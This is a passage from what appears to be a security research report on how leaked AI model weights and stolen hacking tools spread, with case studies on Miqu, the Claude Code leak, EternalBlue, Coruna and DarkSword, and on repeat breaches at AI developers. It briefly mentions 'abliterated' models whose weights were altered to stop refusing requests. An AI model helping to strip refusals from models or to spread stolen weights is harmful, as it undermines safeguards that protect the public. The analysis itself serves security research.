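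Mensch's public response was mild. He proposed an edit to the model's Hugging Face page, titled *Might consider attribution*. In the discussion below it, users made jokes, asked him for the uncompressed weights and suggested a licence called "apache-2.0-but-leaked". The files were still on Hugging Face ten months later. Mistral may have decided that the publicity was worth more than an old model, but a developer wouldn't make that choice about its newest one.

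Other users soon built on the leak. One converted the compressed files back to 16 bits per weight, which couldn't restore the lost detail but let people use the model with ordinary merging software. The recipe in Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* stacks three overlapping blocks of 40 layers from the converted model, turning 80 layers into 120 without any training. Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* interleaves miqu's layers with those of another model. Both pages credit the leaked model and the unreleased Mistral original, and one recommends using Mistral's newer official models instead.

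The makers of both then compressed the results for download. If Mistral had asked Hugging Face to delete Miqu Dev's files, these models would have stayed up until someone found and reported each one. Finding and reporting them wouldn't have been difficult here, because their makers openly named the source.

### Containment in 2026

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, a more recent test of how well a company can contain a leak. Version 2.1.88 included a 59.8-megabyte file that let anyone reconstruct the original code. The leak contained about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, according to CPO Magazine, but no model weights. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging, and an early version of the tool had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*).

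According to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, a user spotted the file on Tuesday morning. Nobody seems to have recorded when the first copy appeared, but PiunikaWeb (2026) and other outlets agree that the code had spread on GitHub within hours. Ars Technica reports that GitHub received Anthropic's takedown notice late the same day. Anthropic acted much faster than Meta did with shawwn's repository, but still too late to stop the code from spreading.

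Estimates of the number of copies vary widely. The Decoder reported more than 8,000, which matches the 8,100 repositories GitHub disabled. But many of those were legitimate copies of material that Anthropic had published on purpose. Legitimate copies can be taken down because GitHub may disable a whole network of forks when it contains more than 100 repositories and the complainant alleges that most of them infringe, according to GitHub's notes on the LLaMA notice. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the leaked repository belonged to a fork network connected to Anthropic's own public repository, according to Tech Defused.

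Anthropic soon narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks. A personal blog, *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, gives an unconfirmed figure of 41,500 forks. The 97 repositories in Anthropic's request are the best-supported count of direct copies on GitHub, but this count excludes copies on other sites and private computers.

The number of takedown requests has also been misreported. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* says Anthropic issued more than 8,100, but that is the number of repositories GitHub disabled after a single notice.

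Even 97 copies are unlikely to all be eliminated. If each had an independent 95% chance of disappearing, the formula used earlier for ransom payments gives a 0.95⁹⁷, or about 0.7%, chance that all of them would disappear. Corsummit, citing the news site Decrypt, reports that mirrors also appeared within minutes of the takedowns on decentralised code-sharing sites, where GitHub's rules don't apply.

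A South Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, got around the notices in another way, by using an AI tool to rebuild the core of Claude Code in a different programming language, Python. Jin published the result as "claw-code" within hours. Corsummit claims this avoids copyright law because the new code is original, but *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, from the legal blog IPKat, calls the question legally untested. Claw-code was not among the 97 repositories in the narrowed notice.

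The first copies of leaked weights would take much longer to make. Kimi K3's files, for example, are about 26,000 times as large as the one Anthropic released by mistake. Nobody could rewrite the weights in another language overnight, because they contain no readable instructions. The nearest equivalent is distillation, which requires running the leaked model and training a new one. Merging and retraining are easier, but the resulting models still contain much of the original.

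### Torrent archives

People had to improvise to share LLaMA when it leaked, but a model leaked today could spread through the distribution system already in place for open-weight models, which people can share legally. By June 2024, a Hugging Face group called AI Torrent was offering torrents of open-weight models. Some were in compressed formats, and some were "abliterated", meaning that someone had altered the weights so the model stopped refusing requests. CBS News found that searching Hugging Face for "abliterated" now brings up more than 8,000 models.

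Interest in torrents has grown with speculation about Hugging Face's future under new owners. 0dev's *Torrenting emerges as a legal, decentralized alternative for downloading AI models* describes Hugging Bay, which lists verified torrents, and llama.garden, which turns models on Hugging Face into torrents. Llama.garden's torrents use Hugging Face as a "web seed", so the first downloaders get the files from its servers until enough other people have them. According to 0dev's *Llama.garden Introduces BitTorrent and Web Seeds for Decentralized LLM Distribution*, llama.garden also ties each torrent to a particular version of the model on Hugging Face so users can detect tampering.

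Both of these features depend on an official copy. A leaked closed model would have no official version to check against, and if Hugging Face deleted an unauthorised upload, the web seed would disappear too. The torrent would then survive only if other people stayed online and had all the pieces between them. The archives' operators might also refuse to list stolen weights, since they present their projects as lawful and could lose the rest of the collection in a lawsuit.

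Still, the archives have spread tools and skills that others can use without the operators' involvement. Llama.garden has published the scripts for managing its sharing servers, so someone with fewer scruples could set up another archive. Many more people now know how to download, check and share very large model files than did in March 2023.

### Who would host a very large model

The past leaks involved models that enthusiasts could run at home or on one rented GPU. The table shows how long each file would take to download at 11 megabytes a second, the speed shawwn reported for the LLaMA torrent. Kimi K3 and Numbat stand in for a leaked frontier model.

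| Files | Size | Download time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code source file | 59.8 MB | 5 seconds |
| Miqu, smallest version | 25.5 GB | 39 minutes |
| LLaMA, all four models | 235 GB | 6 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 39 hours |
| "Numbat" | 7.72 TB | 8 days |

An eight-day wait wouldn't stop a determined collector, and one large hard drive can store the weights. Few collectors could afford the hardware to run a leaked frontier model, though, so probably far more people would have a copy than use it. Many would keep it as a curiosity or in the hope that hardware would get cheaper, but by then free models would probably be better.

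Someone would have to run the model for everyone else. Companies that host open-weight models have the machines and the skills, but they are also identifiable and have money and investors, so the developer could easily sue them. Shawwn warned readers in 2023 that anyone who set up a paid service with LLaMA should expect to hear from Meta's lawyers. The risk would be lower for a host in a country where the developer had little chance of winning in court, or for a criminal using stolen computing power.

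Enthusiasts could also split the rent for a shared machine. At the November price for eight B300s, which can run a model of Kimi K3's size, 50 people would each pay about $1.08 an hour. They would need to trust whoever managed the machine, because that person could read their requests. A criminal would therefore lose privacy, one of the main attractions of having the weights. The rental company could also close the account if it learned what the machine was running.

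Someone with enough chips could also make a smaller model from the leaked one, by distilling it or cutting out parts, and publish that. Only one person or group would have to do this for the smaller model to spread as easily as miqu did. But it would be worse than the original, and it would compete with free models that developers designed to be small.

This limits harm from casual misuse more than harm from well-equipped groups. A government or rival company that lacked the skill to steal the weights could download them and wouldn't need a public host. It would also be hard to catch, since a download leaves far less evidence than a break-in.

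### What takedowns still do

None of the owners got a leaked file back, but the legal notices removed the copies that were easiest to find. They also made the leak riskier for companies and established projects, which have more to lose and tend to comply. Techyon reports that the Heretic project, which publishes altered models, deleted its derivatives of Llama after a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf, even though Llama's weights are public.

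Delay also has some value. In the toy model with a four-month lead, keeping casual users away for the first two weeks would deny them about 23% of the leaked model's value. This would require the developer to act almost immediately and keep finding new copies. Uploaders on GitHub can also file a counter-notice, and the disputed material can return after 10 to 14 days unless the owner goes to court. Copyright also may not cover weights at all.

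Removing the well-known copies can push people towards riskier ones. After the Claude Code leak, criminals used the promise of the code as bait for malware, according to Trend Micro. Such malware infects some people who look for copies and may put off other casual users.

A takedown notice can also confirm that a leak is real. In April 2026, a social media post claimed that the Claude Code leak was an April Fools' joke. Thompson (2026), in *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code*, cited Anthropic's efforts to remove the code as evidence that the leak was real. The developer of a file whose authenticity is in doubt, like Numbat, therefore has a reason to hesitate, since a notice might persuade people with the right hardware that it is worth downloading. But if the file is real, waiting gives the torrent more time to spread.

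## How stolen cyber tools pass from one group to another

The people who shared LLaMA and miqu were mostly enthusiasts, so stolen hacking tools are better evidence of how a valuable secret moves between spies, brokers and criminals. Like model weights, these tools take skilled people a long time to make and cost almost nothing to copy. The most valuable are exploits, programs that use a flaw in other software to break into a device. A zero-day is an exploit for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Once the maker releases a fix, or patch, the exploit works only on unpatched devices.

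### EternalBlue and the Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the Equation Group, a hacking team tied to the NSA. The Shadow Brokers offered the full set to the highest bidder but kept giving parts away, ending with a large free release in April 2017. That release included EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows. According to iVerify (2026), a phone security company, the NSA had used EternalBlue for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

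Microsoft released a patch in March, a month before the tools became public, but many people didn't install it. One agency had kept the EternalBlue exploit to itself for years. In May, about a month after it was published, hackers whom the US and British governments later linked to North Korea used it in WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself from one unpatched computer to the next. The NotPetya attacks followed six weeks later, and Retefe, malware that steals bank logins, used the same exploit later that year. WannaCry and NotPetya each caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

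At least one other group had some of the NSA's tools well before the Shadow Brokers leak. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes an espionage group, which Axios links to China, that used a version of DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. DoublePulsar is an Equation Group program that gives an intruder a hidden way into a computer. An hour later, the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers published DoublePulsar more than a year later.

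Symantec found that Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar differed from the published one. Buckeye's had code for newer versions of Windows and an extra layer of disguise, which the original developers may have added. Buckeye also never used the Equation Group's program for managing its tools, so it probably had only a few of them. Symantec's evidence best fits the explanation that Buckeye captured network traffic, perhaps during an Equation Group attack, and rebuilt the tool from that. Symantec found less support for the explanations that Buckeye got it from a poorly secured server or a rogue insider. If the traffic explanation is right, Buckeye got DoublePulsar without anyone stealing it from the NSA, because the NSA exposed the tool by using it.

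Buckeye had plenty of skill of its own. It delivered DoublePulsar with an exploit tool called Bemstour, which combined a zero-day not used in the NSA's tools with a flaw they shared. Lechtik and Grossman (2019), in *UPSynergy*, took this as a sign that the group developed such capabilities in-house. Within six months, Buckeye had improved Bemstour to work on more kinds of Windows computer.

Buckeye seemed to stop operating in mid-2017, and that November US prosecutors indicted three alleged members. But someone kept using Bemstour and DoublePulsar, with different malware, until at least September 2018. The latest copy of Bemstour that Symantec found dates from 23 March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft fixed the second flaw. Symantec couldn't tell whether Buckeye had carried on in secret or passed the tools to another group.

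### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams stole eight exploit components from his employer, Trenchant, and sold them to a Russian broker. Trenchant is part of the US defence contractor L3Harris and makes exploits for the American government and selected allies. Williams was a general manager there and had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025). He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and received an 87-month prison sentence in February 2026.

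The US Treasury has since indicated that the broker was Operation Zero, according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026). Operation Zero advertised openly for sellers and buyers. It offered rewards of $1 million or more for exploits against American software, according to MeriTalk, and said it resold to customers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

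Official figures for what Williams earned differ. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* gives "up to $4 million" in cryptocurrency, while SecurityWeek cites a State Department figure of $1.3 million. The judge ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, so the larger figure may include payments the broker promised but never made. Williams admitted that his thefts cost his employer $35 million.

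Williams and the broker, Operation Zero, signed written contracts that provided one payment for each sale and further payments over time for support. Neither could have taken the other to court, but the arrangement would have helped with the problem of trust that Arrow and Akerlof described. The broker could stop paying if a component proved useless, and Williams had a reason to keep helping. The contracts could do little to keep the exploits exclusive, because Operation Zero was a reseller.

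The Treasury says Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, but hasn't named the buyer or said when the sale took place. It also imposed sanctions on Oleg Kucherov, who allegedly worked with Operation Zero and is a suspected member of the ransomware group Trickbot. Those links could give criminals a route to the exploits, although nobody has shown that Trickbot received any. Williams's original sale is much better established than the resale, because he confessed to it, while the public evidence for the resale is the Treasury's statement.

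### Coruna

An iPhone exploit kit called Coruna spread further than Williams's tools are known to have. It contains 23 exploits, which users can combine to take over iPhones running software from September 2019 to December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes three users, and Help Net Security's *Coruna* gives the month Google first saw each user.

In February 2025 Google captured parts of an iPhone hacking kit that a surveillance company's customer was using. In July a suspected Russian espionage group was using the kit on hacked Ukrainian websites to attack only selected iPhone users in a particular area. In December a criminal group operating from China put it on a very large number of fake finance and gambling sites. Those sites attacked any vulnerable iPhone, wherever it was, and searched its notes for phrases like "bank account" and for the recovery words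 that unlock cryptocurrency wallets.

Google connected the three groups through their code. The Russian group used the same framework as the surveillance customer to deliver the same exploits, and the criminals' sites delivered those exploits too. On one site, the criminals mistakenly installed a test version that still contained the developers' internal names for the software, which is how Google learned that the kit was probably called Coruna.

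The kit's origin is less certain. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had discovered an earlier spying campaign, Operation Triangulation, when iPhones on its own office network behaved suspiciously. Kaspersky's *Coruna* reports that one of the kit's exploits is an updated version of one from that campaign. The updated version checks for processors that came out after Apple had fixed the flaw it uses. Those checks are useless for that exploit, but they make sense if a developer was maintaining several exploits from shared source code and rebuilt them together.

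iVerify has "some evidence" that Coruna is a leaked US government framework. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) likewise reports only that the kit may have started as an American capability. The dates might suggest that it was among the tools Williams sold, but Google calls the route "unclear" and names no broker. It infers from the three users that there is an active market in "second hand" exploits. That is plausible, though all three could also have got the kit from the same supplier, without any of them passing it to the next.

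### Leaked code and DarkSword

Criminals also build on source code, the readable form in which programmers write software. For example, the source code for Mirai, malware that took over home routers and cameras, appeared online in 2016, and the code for Babuk, a ransomware program, appeared in 2021. Other criminals adapted both into new versions. Someone who has the source code can change the targets or the ransom note without designing the rest. Investigators can often recognise these versions because they keep long stretches of the original code.

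Several groups already had DarkSword, a second iPhone kit, when it leaked in March 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traces its use from November 2025, when one group targeted people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat site. PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, used it in Turkey later that month, and one of the company's customers used it in Malaysia in January. The Russian group that had used Coruna was attacking Ukrainians with DarkSword from at least December. Each group used DarkSword to break into phones, then installed its own spyware.

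The group attacking Saudi users had two exploits for different iPhone versions, but its software mistakenly sent every phone the same one. It also took no account of iOS 18.7, which Apple had released two months earlier. Google concluded that someone had probably written this code months before the group got it or started using it. PARS Defense used DarkSword more carefully, with code that picked the right exploit for each phone. The Russian group's copy also picked the right exploit, but it didn't support iOS 18.7, even though the group used it later than the other two did.

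Google published its findings on 18 March. By 23 March the DarkSword kit was on GitHub, according to iClarified's *Hackers Leak 'DarkSword' iPhone Exploit Used in Real Attacks* (2026). Greg Lesnewisch of the security company Proofpoint told The Hacker News (2026) that someone had copied the kit directly from one of the Russian group's attack sites.

On 26 March another group linked to Russia, TA446, sent a wave of emails posing as invitations from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, with links that led to DarkSword. Proofpoint attributes the emails to TA446 with high confidence and treats TA446 as separate from the group whose site had exposed the kit, according to Security Affairs' *Russia-linked APT TA446 uses DarkSword exploit to target iPhone users*. Proofpoint had not seen TA446 target Apple devices before.

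It isn't known whether any of these attacks worked. Proofpoint blocked the emails sent to its own customers and, according to SecurityWeek, didn't see the part of the kit that breaks out of the phone's browser. But the episode shows how quickly a group can start using a published tool, even against devices it has never attacked before.

### How fast the tools moved and who got them

The table compares the cases in which the public record gives some idea of timing.

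| Tool | Earlier holder | Later user | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | NSA | Makers of WannaCry | About a month after publication |
| DoublePulsar | NSA | Buckeye | Unknown, but over a year before publication |
| Coruna | Surveillance company's customer | Suspected Russian spies | 5 months between first sightings |
| Coruna | Suspected Russian spies | Criminals operating from China | 5 months between first sightings |
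| DarkSword | Suspected Russian spies | TA446 | Roughly 3 to 8 days after publication |

New users picked up published tools within days or weeks, while the Coruna kit took months to appear with each new group. The Coruna figures are the least reliable because they measure the time between Google's first sightings of each user, and any of the three could have had the kit long before Google noticed.

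Only the Williams case gives a clear view of a broker. Operation Zero found Williams a market he could hardly have reached safely by himself. According to the State Department, its owner set up a company in the United Arab Emirates to get around US sanctions. A broker like this also separates the thief from whoever ends up using the tool, so Williams may not know who his exploits went to. iVerify argues that sellers lose control over who uses an exploit once they sell it. The company sells protection against such tools, but its argument fits both the Williams case and Coruna.

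Later users of a stolen tool were sometimes at least as skilled as earlier ones. Buckeye added a zero-day of its own to what it took from the NSA, and PARS Defense handled DarkSword better than the group Google had spotted earlier the same month. A more common difference was that later users chose their targets less carefully. Coruna went from being used against selected targets in Ukraine to being used against anyone who visited a scam site with an old iPhone. Proofpoint thinks having DarkSword led TA446 to try a wider range of targets than usual, including banks, universities and law firms.

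One likely reason is that every use of a zero-day risks revealing it, so an owner who wants to keep it working has to save it for important targets. Apple had fixed the flaws Coruna exploited long before the criminals got it, so they had little to lose by using it widely. TA446 was in a similar position, because DarkSword was already public and patches were available.

### Why old exploits find new buyers

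Apple fixed the flaw behind Coruna's newest browser exploit on 22 January 2024. The criminals were still using that exploit in December 2025, 23 months later. A simple calculation shows why it might have been worth their while. Suppose that half of the people who haven't yet updated do so every three months. The share of phones still open to attack after *t* months is then

*(1/2)^(t/3)*

An exploit can lose most of its value to a spy and still be worth selling to a criminal. In an example with an invented rate of updating, about 0.5% of phones are still unpatched after 23 months. A spy who wants to read one minister's messages would have a 1 in 200 chance of finding the phone unpatched, so the exploit is nearly worthless to them. But half a million phones out of every hundred million would still be vulnerable, which is plenty for someone stealing cryptocurrency. The difference between the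 two users doesn't depend on the invented rate.

Stolen weights are less likely than exploits to pass from governments to ordinary criminals, because they lose their value to both groups at the same time. Once a free model matches a stolen one, neither spies nor criminals have any reason to pay for the stolen file.

They would also have to move faster. As far as Google could see, Coruna took ten months to get from the surveillance customer to the criminals. Most of the recent estimates of the capability lag are seven months or less. In the toy model, even with a seven-month lag, someone who received stolen weights after five months and could run them at once would get only about 8% of their original value. An insider could sell the weights much sooner, and publishing them would make them available to everyone almost immediately.

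### How weights would travel differently

Two of the tools above probably spread because somebody used them. Buckeye seems to have rebuilt DoublePulsar from captured traffic, and someone copied DarkSword from a website that was serving it to visitors. An attacker has to send an exploit to the victim's device, where investigators and rivals can find it. But a thief can write malware with a stolen model and send the victim only the malware, while the weights stay on the thief's own servers. Rivals would have to break into those servers or find an insider to get the weights, so accidental spread is much less likely.

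Outsiders would also have less evidence for tracing a stolen model. Google could track Coruna from group to group because each user left samples of the same code. If three governments used the same stolen model, their attacks might share nothing that an investigator would recognise.

Hardware is another obstacle. TA446 needed only a website and some emails to start using DarkSword. A group that downloaded a model the size of Kimi K3 would need data-centre chips and people who could get it working. Many groups that would try a free exploit wouldn't bother with a model like that. Some might pay to use a copy that someone else was running, as a surveillance company's customers use its tools without building their own. More people could then use the stolen model even if no one made more copies.

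Other differences make a thief more willing to share weights. Every extra user of a zero-day makes its discovery more likely, and a patch then weakens it for everyone who has it, which is a good reason to keep it secret even from friends. No patch can weaken a stolen model, so a government could share it with an ally or a favoured company and lose little. The main risk would be that more people might reveal the theft.

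Exploits are also easier to understand than weights. The exploits in the Coruna kit had detailed notes in fluent English, and Kaspersky expects more groups to adopt the kit because its parts are easy to reuse. Weights are learned numbers with no such notes, but a new holder can use the model without understanding the numbers. They can describe a new task in ordinary language and, with enough chips, train the model further, as hobbyists did with leaked models. The lack of readable code mainly hinders someone who wants to learn how to build the next model.

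Nobody seems to trade openly in stolen weights as Operation Zero did in exploits. A broker can test an iPhone exploit on an iPhone, but testing a frontier model requires a rented machine and specialists. Brokers might still find the trade worthwhile if they already had a government customer that could test the model in its own data centre.

The Williams case is therefore a better guide to how stolen model weights might spread than Coruna's long route to scam websites. Williams was a trusted insider, his buyer already had a government as a customer, and he could keep selling for three years because his employer kept making new exploits. An employee of an AI developer could offer a broker a similar deal. The employee's support would be worth even more to the buyer, since it could include the serving code and help setting up the model. The same employee might also be able to supply the next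 model when the first became outdated.

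## Repeat attacks on the same developer

A thief who wants to keep up with the newest models has to steal more than once. Some companies have had repeated thefts or intrusions. Peter Williams took eight exploit components from the same employer over three years, and Fireworks AI had two intrusions within 18 days in October 2026. A first theft may lead to a second, or both may have the same cause, such as weak security or a very attractive product. Cleaning up thoroughly after an intruder can lower a developer's risk of another theft only if the first theft leads to the second.

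### Boosts and flags

Criminologists have studied repeat crimes against the same victim for decades, mostly burglaries. Farrell and Pease (2017) point out in *Preventing repeat and near repeat crime concentrations* that burglars who have been inside a house know the layout, the way out and what is worth taking. That knowledge makes another burglary more likely than if the first had never happened. Criminologists call this event dependence, or a "boost".

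The other explanation is risk heterogeneity, or a "flag". A house with a weak back door and no neighbours in sight may attract one burglar after another, even if none of them knows about the others. The first burglary flags a risk that was already there but does not cause the second. Both explanations can apply to the same house. Morgan's *Repeat Burglary in a Perth Suburb* found both lasting differences in risk within a small area and a short-term effect of earlier burglaries.

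We can't tell from the share of victims who are attacked again whether a first breach raises the risk of another or whether some firms were at higher risk all along. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 firms face a 50% risk of a breach every year and the other 900 face a 5% risk. In the first year, 50 of the riskier firms and 45 of the safer ones have a breach. If their risks stay the same, about 25 of those 50 and two of those 45 have another breach in the second year. That is about 29% of the firms breached in the first year, compared with 7.5% of the rest. Although no firm's risk has changed, the firms that had a breach in the first year are almost four times as likely to have one in the second.

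In general, if *p* is a firm's yearly risk and it never changes, the risk in the year after a breach is

*average of p + (variance of p ÷ average of p)*

The variance measures how much the firms' risks differ. If every firm had the same risk, the second term would be zero, and a breach at a firm would not help predict whether it would be breached again the following year.

The same figures can arise even if all firms are alike. Suppose every firm normally has a 7.5% risk, which rises to 29% for one year after a breach and then falls back. The table compares the two cases.

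| Firm's history | Unequal risks, no boost | Equal risks, one-year boost |
|---|---|---|
| All firms, in a typical year | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Breach last year | 29% | 29% |
| No breach last year | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Breach two years ago, none last year | 22% | 7.5% |

An analyst could not tell from two years of data which case applies. The cases differ only in the last row, where the boost has worn off but the lasting differences between firms remain. The timing of attacks is therefore more useful than a simple count, especially if second attacks cluster in the days after the first.

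Johnson (2008), in *Repeat burglary victimisation*, tested whether differences between homes could explain repeat burglaries. He simulated burglaries at the 590,856 homes in Merseyside, the English county around Liverpool, and compared the results with 50,691 burglaries that police had recorded there over four years. Making some homes more attractive to burglars than others produced roughly the same concentration of crime as in the police records. The simulation reproduced the timing of repeat burglaries only when each burglary also raised the home's risk of another.

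Johnson measured the mismatch in timing by summing the squared differences between the simulated and recorded figures, so a lower score means a closer fit. The best-fitting simulation combined a boost that faded over time with differences in risk between areas, and scored 6,725. The simulation with only the area differences scored 54,549. For burglary, both explanations seem to be needed.

A fall in risk over time doesn't by itself prove a boost. In the scenario with unequal risks, a breached firm has a 29% risk of another breach in the next year. If it avoids one, its risk in the following year is 22%, because some of the riskiest firms have been breached again and left the group. That decline takes years, though, whereas an intruder with a stolen password would probably return within days or weeks.

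### Counting repeat attacks on computers

There is less evidence on the timing of repeat attacks for computers than for house burglaries. Farrell and Pease summarise a 2004 study by Moitra and Konda of attacks on 6,684 computer sites. More than a quarter of the sites had at least three attacks, and the ten worst-hit averaged 369 each. Repeats were most likely in the first week and tended to be the same type of attack as before, which Farrell and Pease take as a possible sign that the same attackers had returned. This may be a boost, in which attackers return because of what they learned the first time, but an automated program that tries the same trick on the same sites every few days would produce a similar pattern without using anything from its earlier attempts.

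The largest study, however, found that repeat attacks were uncommon. *Repeat victimization by website defacement* (Moneva, Leukfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examined more than 9.1 million cases between January 2010 and April 2017 in which hackers had altered a website, usually to show off. The hackers had reported the attacks themselves to an archive called Zone-H. Only 5.6% of the defacements hit a site already in the data, and only 6.2% of those repeats (31,841 cases) were by a hacker who had defaced the same site before.

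If other attackers carried out the remaining 94% of repeats, the sites were probably hit again because they were vulnerable. About three-quarters of all the defacements were part of mass attacks, which hit many sites in a short time, often through a flaw in shared server software. A hacker running such an attack may not notice that a site has been defaced before.

However, Zone-H normally refuses to register a second attack on the same site within a year, because a listing shows other hackers that the site is vulnerable. The data therefore omit most of the period when a boost would be strongest. Half of the first repeats came more than 527 days after the original attack, mainly because of this rule. Moneva and colleagues think the true share of repeats is probably much higher, since many appear soon after the year is up. The archive also identifies attackers by nickname, so it would miss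 anyone who returned under a new one.

Like AI developers, hospitals hold data worth stealing. The HIPAA Journal's *Large Hospitals and Teaching-Focused Hospitals Face Greater Risk of Data Breaches* describes research in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on breaches that American hospitals reported to the government between October 2009 and December 2016. The reports covered 257 breaches at 216 hospitals, and 33 of them (15%) had more than one breach.

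That is far more than chance would produce. About 5% of the acute care hospitals in the researchers' comparison had any breach at all. If every hospital had the same constant risk, fewer than 3% of those with one breach would have had another. But their risks clearly differed. Hospitals with breaches had a median of 262 beds, compared with 134 for the others, and 37% were major teaching hospitals, compared with 9%. A big hospital has more records to steal and more staff who can make mistakes, both before and after a breach.

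These records also include breaches that didn't involve hacking. *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* follows the same government data to December 2025, for health organisations of all kinds. It classes only 55% of the 6,612 breaches as hacking or other computer incidents. The rest include lost or stolen records and carelessly discarded papers. A hospital that loses a box of files one year and has its email hacked the next counts as a repeat victim, although the lost files are unlikely to have helped the hacker.

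Marti (2024) identifies the technology hospitals buy as one lasting difference between them. Hospitals with vulnerable products had more breaches. Sharing a supplier with other large hospitals also raised the risk, perhaps because criminals have more reason to develop an attack that works on many victims at once. When choosing products, hospitals mostly followed their purchasing groups or the local market leader, and they did little in response to newly exposed flaws. A hospital that keeps the same vulnerable product after a breach therefore remains at higher risk of another.

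The latest British figures on repeat attacks depend heavily on what counts as an attack. The UK technology department's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) found that 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 78% had noticed more than one, and 29% had noticed them at least weekly. Businesses that had been victims of a cyber crime, a narrower category, reported a median of three crimes and a mean of 19. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of victims reported far more crimes than the rest.

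But nearly all of this is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails or messages. About 93% of the businesses that had suffered a cyber crime had suffered this kind. A company can get phishing emails every week without having its secrets stolen each time. DSIT estimates that about 38,000 businesses suffered about 70,000 cyber crimes of other kinds, such as hacking or ransomware, which is 1.8 per victim instead of 19. Some businesses were evidently hit more than once, but the estimates don't show how soon or by whom.

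Security companies' surveys of ransomware victims who paid are weaker evidence than any of these. The companies sell protection against the next attack, so they have an interest in reporting a high rate of repeat attacks. Their respondents may not be typical, and firms that pay may have had worse backups and security to begin with, so risk heterogeneity could again explain some of the repeat attacks. Some respondents may also count a second demand over the same stolen data, like the one Change Healthcare faced, as a second attack.

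None of this evidence is about frontier developers. There are only a few of them, and they obviously have something valuable, so they belong in the high-risk group before any breach. In the example above, a breach is informative because an observer doesn't know whether a firm's risk is 50% or 5%. If the observer already knows it is 50%, a breach doesn't change the estimate. A breach at a frontier developer is still evidence about its defences, which are much harder to judge from outside than its attractiveness as a target. But an observer would expect a high repeat rate among such companies even if intruders learned nothing from earlier thefts.

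### How one theft can help with the next

Intruders can leave themselves a way back in, such as a hidden program or an extra account. The developer may close the route the intruders first used and think the breach is over. If the intruders then return through the access they left behind, the second attack depends entirely on the first, though the two could just as reasonably be called one long attack.

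Outsiders can't easily tell whether the two intrusions at Fireworks AI were connected. The second came through an outside cloud provider, which the intruders might have learned about during the first or found separately. Different people might also have carried out the two intrusions. The short gap between them makes a connection more plausible but doesn't prove it.

Stolen credentials are a more common link between attacks. OpenAI lost some credentials in May 2026, when TeamPCP's attack on TanStack, a collection of web development tools, reached two of its employees' devices. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the group published 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages on 11 May. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days later, confirmed that the intruders had taken "limited credential material"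 from internal source code repositories that the two employees could use, but no other code or information.

OpenAI replaced all the credentials in those repositories, ended users' sessions, temporarily restricted the release of new code and hired an outside firm to investigate. By 13 May, OpenAI had found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no further access by the intruders. That is reassuring about the first two days, but it is weak evidence about whether someone later tried to use a credential that OpenAI had missed. OpenAI also has an interest in describing the loss as small, and outsiders can't check its logs.

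The repositories also held signing certificates, which computers use to check that a program comes from OpenAI. A criminal with a working certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI began replacing the certificates, but it gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps before it cancelled the old one. Cancelling it immediately might have stopped people from installing genuine OpenAI apps or opening them for the first time. In the meantime, OpenAI blocked new software signed with the old certificate from getting Apple's approval, so Macs would reject a fake app by default.

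Missing one credential can be enough. If a company has to replace 100 of them and has a 99% chance of dealing properly with each one, independently of the others, the chance that it gets them all is

*0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%*

A company can replace many credentials in one step, which improves its odds of keeping an intruder out, and most credentials don't give access to anything important. But the intruder needs only one that does, and the company may not have a complete list of what it lost.

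The TanStack attack was the second of its kind to hit OpenAI that spring. According to *OpenAI Confirms Breach After Supply Chain Attack Compromises Employee Devices*, the company had to replace its Mac signing certificates in mid-April because one of its automated systems had downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a free programming library. The article links that attack to a North Korean group. If that is right, two separate groups reached OpenAI through the same general weakness, its use of other people's free software, and neither needed the other's help, which fits risk heterogeneity better than event dependence.

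After the Axios incident, OpenAI had sped up new protections, including a setting that makes computers wait before installing newly published software. The two employees' devices didn't yet have the new configuration, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

Intruders also learn things that a company can't replace the way it replaces a password. They may find out where it stores its models, what it calls them internally, which employees have access and which contractors are careless. The best example involving a frontier developer is the group that found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with the help of details that other hackers had stolen from Mercor. Event dependence can therefore exist even when the two attacks involve different intruders and different companies.

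Farrell and Pease describe how burglars often try a similar house nearby after a success, and call the second crime a "near repeat". AI developers share cloud companies, contractors and programming tools, so a thief who has stolen from one may know a good deal about how to steal from another. A breach at one developer could therefore raise the risk for its competitors, even those that have never had a breach.

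A thief can also study stolen weights for weaknesses that affect the developer's live service as well.

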